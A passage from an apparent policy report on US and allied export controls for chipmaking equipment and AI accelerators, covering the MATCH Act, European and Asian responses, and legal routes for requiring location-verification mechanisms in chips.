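The deadline and the rule on servicing have changed since the spring. The first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), set a 150-day deadline, and FDD Action said the bill would end the servicing of machines already in China. The April committee text extended the deadline to 240 days and required a licence for servicing. Baumgartner's June amendment to the House defence bill kept the 240-day deadline and the licence requirement, added consultation with allies on which equipment to list, and let officials keep their findings about allies confidential.

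| Version | Time for allies to align | Servicing restricted machines in China |
|---|---|---|
| First House text, spring 2026 | 150 days | Would end, according to supporters |
| House committee text, April 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Needs a licence |
| Proposed House amendment, June 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Needs a licence |
| Deal reported in early December 2026 | 150 days | Needs US permission |

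The last row comes from news reports because the negotiators had not published their text. Faisal reports that the negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing, which would bring the bill close to the House position on that point. But they apparently kept the shorter deadline. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, allies would have until late May 2027 instead of late August.

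*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 8 December 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the bill is too broad and may slip to 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time.

### How the allies have responded

The Netherlands has fought the MATCH Act hardest. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch MPs also wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

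ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act's controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). ASML's finance chief argues that restricting sales would push Chinese competitors to develop their own machines faster.

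Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing".

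Šefčovič also insisted that EU controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). This does not really answer the American complaint, because FDD Action objects to sales that Dutch rules allow, which better enforcement would not stop. The two sides disagree about how strict the controls should be, which makes the dispute harder to settle than one about smuggling.

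Japan has a similar stake through Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. South Korea's stake is different. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China, but the House texts exempt existing factories there owned by companies from outside China and the other listed countries. But if a Korean toolmaker's products were on the list, South Korea would face the same deadline as the Netherlands. Neither Japan nor South Korea seems to have campaigned against the bill as publicly as the Netherlands has.

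If the bill passes, the Dutch also plan to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that cites Reuters. Non-enforcement has a precedent, since the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But this time Congress would be giving direct orders, and it wrote the deadlines because it did not trust the executive to act. Reagan could end the pipeline measures by himself, but a president who wanted to end these controls would have to either ignore the law or get Congress to change it.

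### Could "align or be covered" work for accelerators?

Congress could give South Korea, Japan, the UK and other countries that design AI chips a deadline to require chip security mechanisms, and apply the US requirement to exports from any country that missed it. Both measures would address what CNAS (2026) describes as a coordination problem, in which no ally wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. For accelerators, this is the coverage problem, and a common deadline would ease it.

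The threat would work differently for accelerators, because those above the 3A090 thresholds are already subject to the EAR almost everywhere through the tools used to make them. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would extend US jurisdiction over machines that Washington does not fully control today. By aligning, Seoul would therefore be getting the United States to refrain from using jurisdiction it already has.

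If Washington suspended its own duty through an equivalence clause, the offer could be easier to accept, because Korean officials could tell their parliament that a Korean law had replaced an American one. The offer would depend on Congress passing the Chip Security Act or something like it, because Washington cannot suspend the duty until American chips carry it.

FuriosaAI, whose first production batch was 4,000 chips, is much smaller than ASML, which made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A government may fight less hard for a company of FuriosaAI's size, but it may also see the company as the start of a national industry and resist anything that burdens it early. If a location service cost a fixed $2 million a year to run, a company with 4,000 chips in use would pay $500 per chip each year, and one with 4 million would pay 50 cents.

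The United States would also gain less from extending its jurisdiction to allied chip designers than to allied toolmakers. The MATCH Act targets chipmaking machines that China can't make in comparable quality and volume, so a Chinese factory has no good substitute if an ally refuses to sell. No allied start-up is that hard to replace as a supplier of accelerators, and a buyer who disliked tracking could consider Huawei.

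The MATCH Act calls for allies to refuse sales, which could make ASML lose much of its business in China. A hardware requirement should do the ally far less economic harm, because the Korean designer could keep selling to Japan and the Emirates. It would still burden the designer's engineers and customers who did not want to be tracked.

Compliance would be harder to judge than it is for machine exports, where customs records show whether a shipment went to China. To find out whether Korea's requirement had the same practical effect as the American one, officials would need to know whether the firmware worked, how many chips had stopped responding and what Korean regulators did about it. Backsliding would be even harder to spot, because a ministry could leave the law unchanged but stop following up on unresponsive chips. A rule that restored US controls automatically would need a measurable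 trigger, such as the share of chips that had passed a check in the past three months.

The deadline would have to change too. The June text of the Chip Security Act would give Commerce a year to finish its rule. If allies had 240 days from enactment, their time would run out about four months before they knew what to match. Counting the 240 days from the final rule would be fairer. If Commerce finished it at the end of 2027, allies would have until late August 2028, enough time to pass regulations and write firmware but not to design new chips.

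The design could therefore carry over as a conditional exemption, with a later deadline and a clear test of equivalence. Used only as a threat, it would probably fail against Korea, the government that matters most. Korea has two of the designers closest to large sales and a domestic foundry that can make their chips. It also makes memory that American companies badly need.

### Blocking laws

An ally that did not want to align with US rules could use a blocking statute, a law that forbids its companies to comply with certain foreign rules. Britain has had one since 1980 and Canada since 1985. South Korea appears to have no general law of this kind, so it would have to pass one or pressure its companies informally.

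The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute bars European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, unless the European Commission gives them permission, and lets them sue for losses. The EAR are not on the list, but the Commission could add them.

The EU's blocking statute has a poor record. In 2018 the Commission updated it to protect trade with Iran after the United States restored sanctions, yet the French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project within months because it had much more to lose in America than in Iran. The French chip designer VSORA would face the same choice, since it needs TSMC and probably American design software to make its chips. A blocking order would force it to break either French or American rules, and the American penalty could put it out of business.

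Blocking laws work less well against a hardware requirement than against a ban on sales. Britain could respond to the US sales ban in 1982 by ordering John Brown to deliver turbines, but it would make little sense to order Graphcore to leave out a security feature that its customers might want anyway. An ally could more plausibly forbid companies from reporting to US authorities. The British Act lets ministers stop companies from giving commercial information to foreign authorities, so Graphcore could build in location verification but be barred from sending the results to BIS. Letting a British agency hold the records would avoid much of that conflict.

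The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since the end of 2023, is a newer option. It allows the EU to answer economic pressure with tariffs, limits on public contracts and other trade measures, without leaving its own companies caught between US and EU law. *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation*, a December 2026 article from The Hague Insider, suggests that the Commission is considering how to respond. The EU has threatened retaliation against the United States more often than it has carried it out, but American negotiators would still have to consider the risk.

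### Chinese measures against companies that comply

China can punish companies for obeying American rules. In January 2021 its commerce ministry issued regulations that let it forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and let Chinese companies sue those that comply anyway. A sanctions law passed that June gives a similar right to sue anyone who carries out "discriminatory" foreign measures. In May 2025 the ministry warned that helping to enforce American restrictions on Huawei's Ascend accelerators could break that law.

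In October 2025 China sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for assisting a US government investigation into Chinese shipping. The following month it suspended the sanctions for a year as part of a wider truce with Washington.

Designers with more business in China would worry more about this. FuriosaAI sells little or nothing there. Samsung has factories, customers and suppliers in the country, and would have more to fear from a Chinese order than from losing Rebellions as a foundry customer. Beijing could therefore pressure Korean designers through companies that do not design accelerators. It has already objected to the American bills. An embassy spokesman said that disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

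A duty to track chips in every destination would be somewhat easier for a designer to defend in Beijing than a ban aimed at China, because the designer could say that it tracks the chips it sells in Japan in the same way. But Chinese officials might not be persuaded, since the purpose of the tracking is to keep the chips out of China.

### Leaving, or designing America out

Some organisations have tried to avoid US rules by moving abroad. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published standard for the basic commands a processor understands, which anyone can use without paying for a licence. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and an American foundation managed the standard. Some members worried that US trade restrictions might interfere, and in November 2019 the foundation announced that it would move to Switzerland. It was incorporated there in 2020 as RISC-V International.

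RISC-V International's move to Switzerland reassured members in China and Europe, but US export rules had barely restricted the standard, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) generally do not cover published standards. In 2023, several members of Congress still urged the administration to restrict American companies' work on RISC-V with China.

An accelerator designer would gain even less by moving. Section 734.9(h) depends on the tools and the factory, so a chip made by TSMC would be subject to the EAR whether its designer was in Seoul, Zurich or Abu Dhabi. If the designer moved from Korea to the Emirates, it would also no longer be in a country whose designers can become authorized, and foundries would have to treat its chips with more suspicion. By contrast, Tenstorrent, which uses RISC-V in its own chips, moved to California.

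Moving could still make fines harder to collect, but the US could then restrict the company's access to foundries and software, which would hurt a chip designer far more than a fine.

Companies can reduce their use of American technology over time, as happened with commercial satellites. After the United States put satellites under its strict arms export rules in 1999, European manufacturers began to advertise satellites free of controlled American parts. American component makers lost business, while the customers the rules were meant to stop found other suppliers. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to more flexible rules in 2014.

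Designers have less room to reduce American content in accelerators, because foundries make them with American equipment. A rule that counts any American content, as the MATCH Act would for equipment, also removes the reward for reducing that content only partly. Companies and their governments would then have a reason to replace all of it, which for advanced chips would take many years and a great deal of public money. They are more likely to pay for this if they expect the United States to keep adding conditions. A single location check probably would not persuade South Korea or the European Union to start replacing American technology, but it would add to grievances that already include the Diffusion Rule and the MATCH Act.

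## Putting the requirement into each country's own law

Washington would have less reason to threaten its allies if each of them required chip security mechanisms under its own law. Most of these governments already control exports of fast accelerators, so they would be adding a condition to an existing permit system. None appears to require anything in the chip itself yet.

A government that wanted to cover all of the Korean designer's sales would probably need two different powers. Under export law, it can refuse to let a chip leave the country or set terms for its export, but this doesn't cover chips that stay in the country. Requiring a feature in every chip sold is product regulation, which normally belongs to another ministry and another statute, and usually doesn't cover chips made for customers abroad.

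### A shared threshold of 6,000

The EU added advanced computing chips to its dual-use list, which names civilian goods with military uses, on 15 November 2025. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) has a new entry, 3A501.a.16, for any integrated circuit with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and another, 4A507, for computers and circuit boards that contain such a chip. Law firm Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) mentions only field-programmable devices, chips that a buyer can reconfigure, as its example of the new chip controls, so readers who rely on summaries could miss these entries.

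The EU calculates TPP with the same formula as the United States, but its test has no performance density measure and no exclusion for chips sold outside the data-centre market. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 6,700, therefore seems to need a licence to leave the EU.

The Commission's worked example wrongly gives 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second as enough to reach 6,000. Under the formula, that speed scores 4,800, which is the US threshold. The correct figure is 375 trillion, as in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025), a briefing from Japan's trade ministry. The formula presumably takes precedence over the example, but a company with a chip between the two speeds should ask its licensing authority.

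Other governments have adopted nearly the same entry. Britain replaced its national entry with 3A501a16 on 16 December 2025, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's notice to exporters, *NTE 2025/30* (2025). Japan and South Korea had controlled a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. An accelerator that used only a standard server slot, at roughly 128 gigabytes per second, could therefore escape this control however fast it calculated. Japan dropped the data-rate condition from 14 February 2026. South Korea's ministry planned to do the same on 1 September 2026, according to the law firm BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). Exporters should confirm that the final text kept the change.

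Canada is further behind. In April, the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2026) proposed adding advanced computing chips to item 5506. The government said it had negotiated the wording to match its partners' controls, which suggests the same threshold. It expected as many as 40 countries to adopt consistent rules. Justice Canada's *Export Control List* (2026) did not yet include the change in late May.

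A threshold of 6,000 leaves out several chips that the United States covers:

| Chip | TPP | Under US 3A090? | At or above 6,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSORA Jotunn8 | About 25,600 | Yes | Yes |
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | About 16,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Preferred Networks MN-Core 2 | About 6,300 | Yes | Yes |
| Graphcore Bow IPU | About 5,600 | Yes | No |
| Axelera Europa | 5,032 | Yes | No |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 4,096 | Yes, because of its density | No |

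FuriosaAI's RNGD is the most awkward omission. If South Korea tied a hardware requirement to its own control list, the requirement would apply to Rebellions but not to FuriosaAI. The ministry could set a lower threshold for Korean exporters, but South Korea's rules would then be stricter than those of Japan and the EU.

Israel and India do not appear to have a TPP entry in their control lists. Both base their lists largely on that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group whose members must all agree to changes. The Wassenaar list's older entry for computers, which the EU list also carries, measures arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, and a processor that cannot do such arithmetic scores zero. Most AI accelerators work with much shorter numbers. Intel's Israeli-designed Gaudi 3 would score zero. NextSilicon built its Maverick-2 chip for scientific computing, so it does handle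 64-bit arithmetic, and a large machine with many of these chips could reach the limit.

### Who can refuse an export or set its terms

In the EU, the Commission updates the common list and each member state issues the licences. The Commission adopted the 2025 update on 8 September, and it took effect 68 days later, after Parliament and the member states had time to object. French officials would decide on VSORA's exports and Dutch officials on Axelera's. Either country could make location verification a condition of a licence without waiting for an EU decision, so the two designers could face different terms for the same customer. A uniform condition would need either an agreement among the licensing authorities or an amendment to the dual-use regulation, which Parliament and the member states would have to pass.

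Member states can also control goods outside the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. Some did this before the EU acted. *Amendments to Canada's Export Control List* (Horwitz, FitzGerald and Mesesan, 2024) lists France and Spain among the countries that had controls on advanced semiconductors and quantum computers in force or in development. The Netherlands could use the same power to control Europa, which scores below 6,000.

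A licence condition works only where the exporter needs an individual licence. The EU's general authorisation EU001 lets exporters send most listed goods to a few close partners, including Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States. EU001 would usually cover a sale from France to a Japanese data centre. The EU would have to remove accelerators from EU001, or change its terms, before a French official could require a mechanism in those chips.

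**Britain** can change its control list by secondary legislation, which ministers make under an existing Act. The December change took effect 26 days after the notice to exporters. The Export Control Joint Unit, part of the Department for Business and Trade, issues licences and can attach conditions to them. Northern Ireland follows the EU list directly, so a British requirement that went beyond the EU's would have to be handled separately there.

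In **Japan**, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export listed goods. The cabinet sets the general categories and METI sets the technical limits, so the ministry can change a TPP threshold itself. The Act allows conditions on permits, but only the minimum needed to ensure that the exporter carries out the permitted transaction properly. METI could probably defend a location check on a shipment to a country with a diversion problem, but would find it harder to defend one on a sale to a Canadian university.

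Canada's cabinet decides what goes on the export control list, and the foreign minister issues permits under the Export and Import Permits Act and sets their terms. The government published a draft of the last comparable change, the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024), on 21 December 2024, and the amended list took effect about four months later, on 25 April 2025.

Officials expect the Canadian proposal to create very little work because Canada makes few of the goods concerned. They estimate 15 extra permit applications in the first year and 22 in the tenth, each taking half an hour and costing $18.91. A duty to build and run a hardware governance mechanism would cost far more, and the government would have to redo its analysis. Exports to the United States would need no permit, so Taalas could send untracked chips to an American customer. US law would then govern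 where the chips went next.

In **Israel**, the economy ministry licenses sales of dual-use goods to civilian customers under a 2006 order, and the defence ministry handles sales to military customers. Before either ministry could set terms for ordinary sales of accelerators, the government would have to add them to the list of controlled goods, which it could do by order, without a new law.

India's list is SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). The Directorate General of Foreign Trade, part of the commerce ministry, amends it by notification and grants licences after consulting other ministries. India could therefore act as quickly as Japan. But C-DAC and Krutrim have no accelerators to export, so for now an Indian rule would mainly affect foreign chips leaving Indian data centres.

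### When the chips never enter the designer's country

All these systems control goods that cross the country's own border, so they miss chips that go straight from TSMC to a foreign customer.

Brokering controls, which regulate residents who arrange sales between two foreign countries, cover part of the gap. The EU's definition of brokering includes a company selling its own goods that are located abroad. But for dual-use goods, the EU generally requires a permit only if the company knows, or the authorities have warned it, that the goods may be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. A routine sale to an Emirati AI company would not need a permit.

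The design files are a better point of control. TSMC cannot make a chip until the designer sends it the layout, and export laws cover technology as well as goods. Canada's proposal extends to technical data needed to develop or produce a listed item, and officials expect some of this data to be exported by email or through the cloud. A permit to send files to Taiwan could require every chip made from them to carry a mechanism. The condition would apply wherever the chips went, including to customers in the designer's own country.

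Governments would have to check that their technology entries cover a customer's layout files for a listed chip, since lawmakers wrote many of these entries for factory know-how. The condition also would not apply to designs already at the foundry, so existing chips such as Jotunn8 could continue under the old terms unless the designer needed to send a revised layout.

### South Korea, step by step

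The Korean designer, whose accelerator has a TPP of 16,000, is subject to South Korea's Foreign Trade Act, which requires a permit to export strategic items. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources lists those items in a Public Notice, which it can amend without going to the National Assembly.

The fastest option is a condition on one permit. Under Korea's general law on administration, officials may attach conditions to a permit they have discretion to refuse, as long as each condition serves the permit's purpose and demands no more than necessary. The ministry could require monthly location checks for the designer's Emirati shipment. This might take only weeks if the designer already had the firmware.

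Single conditions would treat exporters unevenly, and a designer could not plan a product around them. A general rule would take the following steps:

1. **Choose the chips.** The ministry could use the new entry 3A501.a.16 as it stands, or set a lower threshold to include RNGD.
2. **Write the technical standard.** Designers, cloud providers and the state agency that classifies strategic items would need to agree on what counts as a mechanism, how often a chip must answer and who runs the servers. Three to six months seems realistic, since Korea could borrow from the American rule once Commerce had written it.
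3. **Publish a draft and take comments.** The ministry allowed 30 days for this in 2026.
4. **Pass regulatory review.** A government committee examines important new burdens on business, which could add up to two months, partly alongside the comments.
5. **Adopt the rule and give companies time.** Firmware might need six months. The rule would have to accept inspections for chips without secure keys.

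The formal steps are quick. In 2026 the ministry planned to bring a draft into effect in 50 days. For an earlier change, it put 21 new items out for comment on 6 December 2024, the Asia Business Daily reported, and published the final list 12 weeks later, on 28 February 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea*. With the technical work and the time for firmware included, a general rule could bind exporters about a year to 15 months after the ministry decides to write it.

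The 2026 draft also contains a useful model. Exporters used to sign an undertaking with each application, and the ministry proposed moving its terms into the Notice as a new Article 18-3. Under the proposed article, exporters must verify who the buyer and end user are. If they later doubt a customer's identity or intended use, even after the sale, they must stop exporting to that customer and consult the authorities. They must also consult the authorities before agreeing to a resale or reexport.

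Those duties would give a failed location check legal consequences. If the Emirati buyer's accelerators stopped responding to checks, or responded from somewhere else, the Korean designer would have grounds for doubt and would have to suspend its next shipment and call the ministry. At present the designer might never find out about smuggling, because a buyer who means to smuggle chips will not ask for consent to resell them.

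The main legal risk is that Article 18-3 only requires exporters to check and consult, while a hardware requirement would make them change a product. A ministry notice cannot create a heavy new duty without a basis in the Foreign Trade Act. If a Korean court found no such basis, the government would have to ask the National Assembly to amend the Act. Even an uncontested bill could take a year to pass, and new laws commonly take effect six months later. The ministry might prefer to seek the amendment at the start, because unlicensed exports are crimes in Korea and prosecutors need a clear offence.

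The designer's sales to Japan and the Emirates would not normally pass through Korean ports. To cover them, the ministry would have to attach the condition to the permit for sending design files to Taiwan, or use its separate power to license brokering between foreign countries. Korean law on brokering is broader than EU law, because it can require a permit for brokering strategic items even when no weapons use is suspected. But to use the brokering power, the ministry would have to establish that a company selling its own chips counts as a broker.

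Rebellions is the opposite case because Samsung makes its chips in Korea. Rebellions' exports pass through Korean customs, so an ordinary permit condition would work, but a condition on exporting design files would not, because none go abroad. The ministry would need both methods to treat the two kinds of designer alike. Neither method would cover a Rebel-Quad that Rebellions sold to a Korean telecoms company, unless that company later exported it.

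### Requiring a mechanism in every chip sold at home

To apply the requirement to chips sold at home, a country needs product law. The closest existing example is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act covers companies that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so Nvidia, Rebellions and VSORA would face the same rules for a chip sold in Germany.

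Many of the Act's requirements would help location verification. Manufacturers must protect products against unauthorised access, deliver security updates and deal with vulnerabilities for years after the sale. Processors with security-related functions are among the "important" products that face stricter assessment, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives the technical descriptions of such categories. A designer that adds protected keys and signed firmware to comply would have much of what it needs for a signed location reply.

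But the Act does not require any product to report its location. It even discourages such reporting, because a product may process only the data it needs for its intended purpose, and an accelerator does not need location data to run a model. The Commission can add product categories, but Parliament and the member states would have to add a new kind of requirement. They would also have to accept using a law about protecting users for export control.

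One member state, such as France, could go first by drafting a rule for accelerators sold on its territory, but it would have to notify the Commission and normally wait at least three months before adopting it. Other member states could object that the rule divided the single market, and France would have to justify it on security grounds. Meanwhile, buyers could get untracked chips from a Belgian distributor.

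The other governments have less existing law to use. Britain's product-security regime covers consumer devices that connect to networks, so it does not apply to data-centre accelerators. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Israel regulate things like electrical safety and radio interference, but those powers do not suit a duty to prove a chip's location. Each government would probably need new legislation. Under world trade rules, they would also normally have to notify other countries of a new technical standard and give them time to comment, although a government can invoke a security exception.

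India may be the exception, because its government could try to extend an existing scheme to accelerators without a new Act. India requires registration and testing for many electronic products, and in 2024 it added security requirements for surveillance cameras, including checks on their hardware and software. But a camera standard protects the camera's owner, and Indian importers could argue that tracking accelerators serves a different purpose.

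#### Conditions on public money

A government that cannot compel every chip designer can still attach conditions to its grants. In 2025 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, awarded Axelera up to €61.6 million to develop its Titania chip, and Openchip is part of the same programme. Neither company has finished its chip, so a grant condition could still require both designs to include secure keys.

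The EU's Chips Act of 2023 already ties duties to public support. In a supply crisis, the Commission can require factories with a special status under the Act to put certain orders first. The EU has been revising the Act, and the revision could make a chip security mechanism a condition of support for accelerator design. Parliament and the member states would have to agree to this condition. It would bind only companies that took the money, so a designer with private backing could avoid it by refusing the grant.

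National programmes offer similar openings. South Korea's government said in December 2025 that it would focus research funding on chips for running AI models, according to MLex's *South Korea unveils strategies to strengthen AI chip sectors* (2025). Britain has promised to spend up to £100 million as an early customer for British AI hardware, which could matter to Fractile and Olix. Israel already attaches lasting conditions to research grants, such as requiring companies to get approval before moving the resulting know-how abroad. A similar clause could require any accelerator developed with the funding to include a hardware governance mechanism.

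#### Public procurement

Governments also buy accelerators or help others buy them. The Council of the EU describes planned AI "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 advanced chips and an estimated cost of €3–5 billion. One such site would use 25 times as many chips as FuriosaAI's first batch. If the tender required location verification, every designer that wanted the contract would have to offer it.

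European buyers may specify technical features related to what they are buying, as long as the requirement is proportionate and doesn't unfairly exclude bidders. A public data centre can plausibly justify requiring a location-tracking mechanism by saying that it wants to know where its equipment is. It would have more trouble requiring the bidder to put the same mechanism in chips for other customers.

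Procurement would do little directly against smuggling, because public supercomputing centres are unlikely to smuggle chips, but it could pay for the engineering. Once a small designer has written the firmware and set up the servers for one large public customer, extending them to its other chips should cost much less. Procurement also needs no new statute in most of the seven jurisdictions, so it is a sensible first step for a government unsure of its legal powers.

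### Malaysia's permit for American chips

A country can also regulate accelerators that other countries design. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for American AI chips leaving or passing through its territory. The trade ministry issued a directive under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, an existing "catch-all" power over goods that are not on the control list, and the rule took effect the day it was announced.

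Malaysia requires a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* links the directive to concern that smugglers were using Malaysia to get around US controls.

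The ministry said that all such shipments would need a permit, but its legal power was narrower. Section 12 concerns goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and it depends on what the exporter knows or suspects. A trader who believed, or claimed to believe, that the chips were for an ordinary cloud company could argue that the section did not apply. Putting the chips on Malaysia's Strategic Items List would remove that argument. The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations* reported that the ministry described the directive as a way to close gaps while it considered listing the chips.

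The directive also covers only chips of "US origin". The Korean accelerator is not of US origin, even though the EAR apply to it, so it could pass through a Malaysian port without this permit, while an Nvidia chip of the same speed might need one. The directive also does not apply to chips that stay in Malaysia and that Chinese customers use over the internet. It does not require a chip security mechanism, although the ministry could presumably ask for one before granting a permit.

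Little is publicly known about enforcement, including how many permits the ministry has granted or refused. The best indirect evidence is that BIS still added Malaysia to its licence list 16 months after the directive. The directive had evidently not reassured US officials, though they may have been reacting partly to earlier shipments or to remote access, which it does not address.

Malaysia shows that a packaging and transit hub can act within a day if it already has a broad enough law. A version of its rule that defined chips by performance instead of origin would treat Korean and American accelerators alike.

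### The seven jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | Current control on accelerators | Power to condition exports | Power to require features at home | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | TPP of 6,000 or more, since November 2025 | Yes, through each member state's licences | Needs an EU law; the Cyber Resilience Act covers security, not location | 27 licensing authorities, and a general authorisation for close partners |
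| UK | Matches the EU entry, since December 2025 | Yes | Needs new law; current rules cover consumer devices | Designers' chips ship from Taiwan |
| Japan | TPP of 6,000 or more, since February 2026 | Yes, but only the minimum necessary | Needs new law | Justifying a condition on low-risk sales |
| South Korea | TPP of 6,000 or more; ministry planned to drop the data-transfer test in September 2026 | Yes, case by case; a general rule may need a firmer legal basis | Needs new law | RNGD scores too low, and sales at home are not exports |
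| Canada | Proposed in April 2026 | Yes, once the chips are on the list | Needs new law | List change unfinished in May 2026, and no permit for exports to the US |
| Israel | No TPP entry apparent | Yes, for listed goods | Needs new law; grant conditions could help | Accelerators must first go on the list |
| India | No TPP entry apparent | Yes, for listed goods | Could try to extend its electronics registration scheme | No entry, and no accelerators of its own to export |

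## Negotiating an agreement among chip-designing countries

Most of the seven jurisdictions could impose a hardware requirement on their own designers, but the first to do so would burden its companies while buyers turned to designers in the other jurisdictions. An agreement would let several governments impose the requirement together. They have coordinated export controls since 1949, but not requirements for features inside a product, so the existing arrangements are useful mainly as examples of how to organise an agreement.

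### What negotiators would have to decide

Negotiators would first have to choose the founding members. A small group can agree on a text faster, but it must control enough of the chip supply that buyers can't easily go elsewhere. The founders could be the countries where designers are based or the countries where foundries make the chips. Taiwan has none of the designers in the inventory, but TSMC makes chips for eight of the nine designers that have a data-centre accelerator.

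The members would then have to decide what to promise. They could all require the same mechanism, such as a signed reply to a location server, which is easier to compare across countries. They could instead promise the same result and let each country choose its method, which suits a group in which some chips have secure keys and others do not.

The agreement could be a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty creates duties under international law but usually needs parliamentary approval, and in the United States the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Ministers can sign a political commitment quickly, but their successors can drop it just as quickly. In either case, countries would need national laws to bind the chip designers.

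Because designers release new chips every year or two, members also need a way to change the list of covered chips without renegotiating the whole agreement. If every change requires unanimity, one member can block any update.

Finally, members should get something that outsiders do not, such as easier export licences, access to the newest chips or relief from a US rule that would otherwise apply to them. A country that gets the same treatment whether or not it joins has little reason to accept the common rules.

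### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, and each member put the lists into its national law. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union generally needed the consent of all the others.

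CoCom's members accepted this veto because they shared an adversary and the United States had a lot to offer or withhold. A 1951 American law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Few governments today would give their partners a veto over accelerator sales.

Even with the veto, CoCom depended on each country to enforce the rules. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the machines' computer controls. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that it was selling simpler models. After the case became public in 1987, Japan raised its penalties and the US Congress restricted imports from the company. A hardware requirement would have the same weakness if a ministry accepted what a designer told it without checking.

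CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and now has 42. South Korea, Japan, the UK, Canada, India and every EU country except Cyprus belong to it. Neither China nor Israel is a member, though Israel follows the arrangement's control lists.

Wassenaar's members agree by consensus on which goods to control, but each country decides alone which sales to license. For the more sensitive goods, a member should tell the others if it approves a sale that one of them recently refused. This discourages members from undercutting each other but can't stop them.

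Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia can block any of them. Russia has blocked many proposals since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it would have no reason to approve a requirement designed to enforce American chip controls. Other members have responded by agreeing on controls among themselves and adopting them separately. The EU, British and Japanese entries for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more seem to have come about this way, which would explain why they are nearly identical.

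Governments can agree on a common performance threshold without Russia, a treaty or a new organisation. But the EU, British and Japanese controls took effect more than two years after the United States published its current thresholds in October 2023, and Canada's were still unfinished in late May 2026. If a hardware requirement met similar delays, buyers could still get untracked chips from the countries that had not yet adopted it.

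### How three countries aligned their equipment controls

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were able to move faster when they aligned their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 because their companies dominated the supply of the most advanced machines. They reached an understanding in Washington in late January but did not publish a text.

| Country | Announced | In force | Main coverage |
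|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 October 2022 | October 2022, in stages | Equipment for advanced chip factories in China, and help from American engineers |
| Japan | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 23 types of equipment, without naming China |
| Netherlands | 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | ASML's newer deep ultraviolet machines and some deposition equipment |

Seven months from an understanding to working controls is quick for export diplomacy, but Chinese factories used the time to stock up on machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. Some of those deliveries were older models or filled orders from previous years, so the rush to beat the controls does not explain all of the increase.

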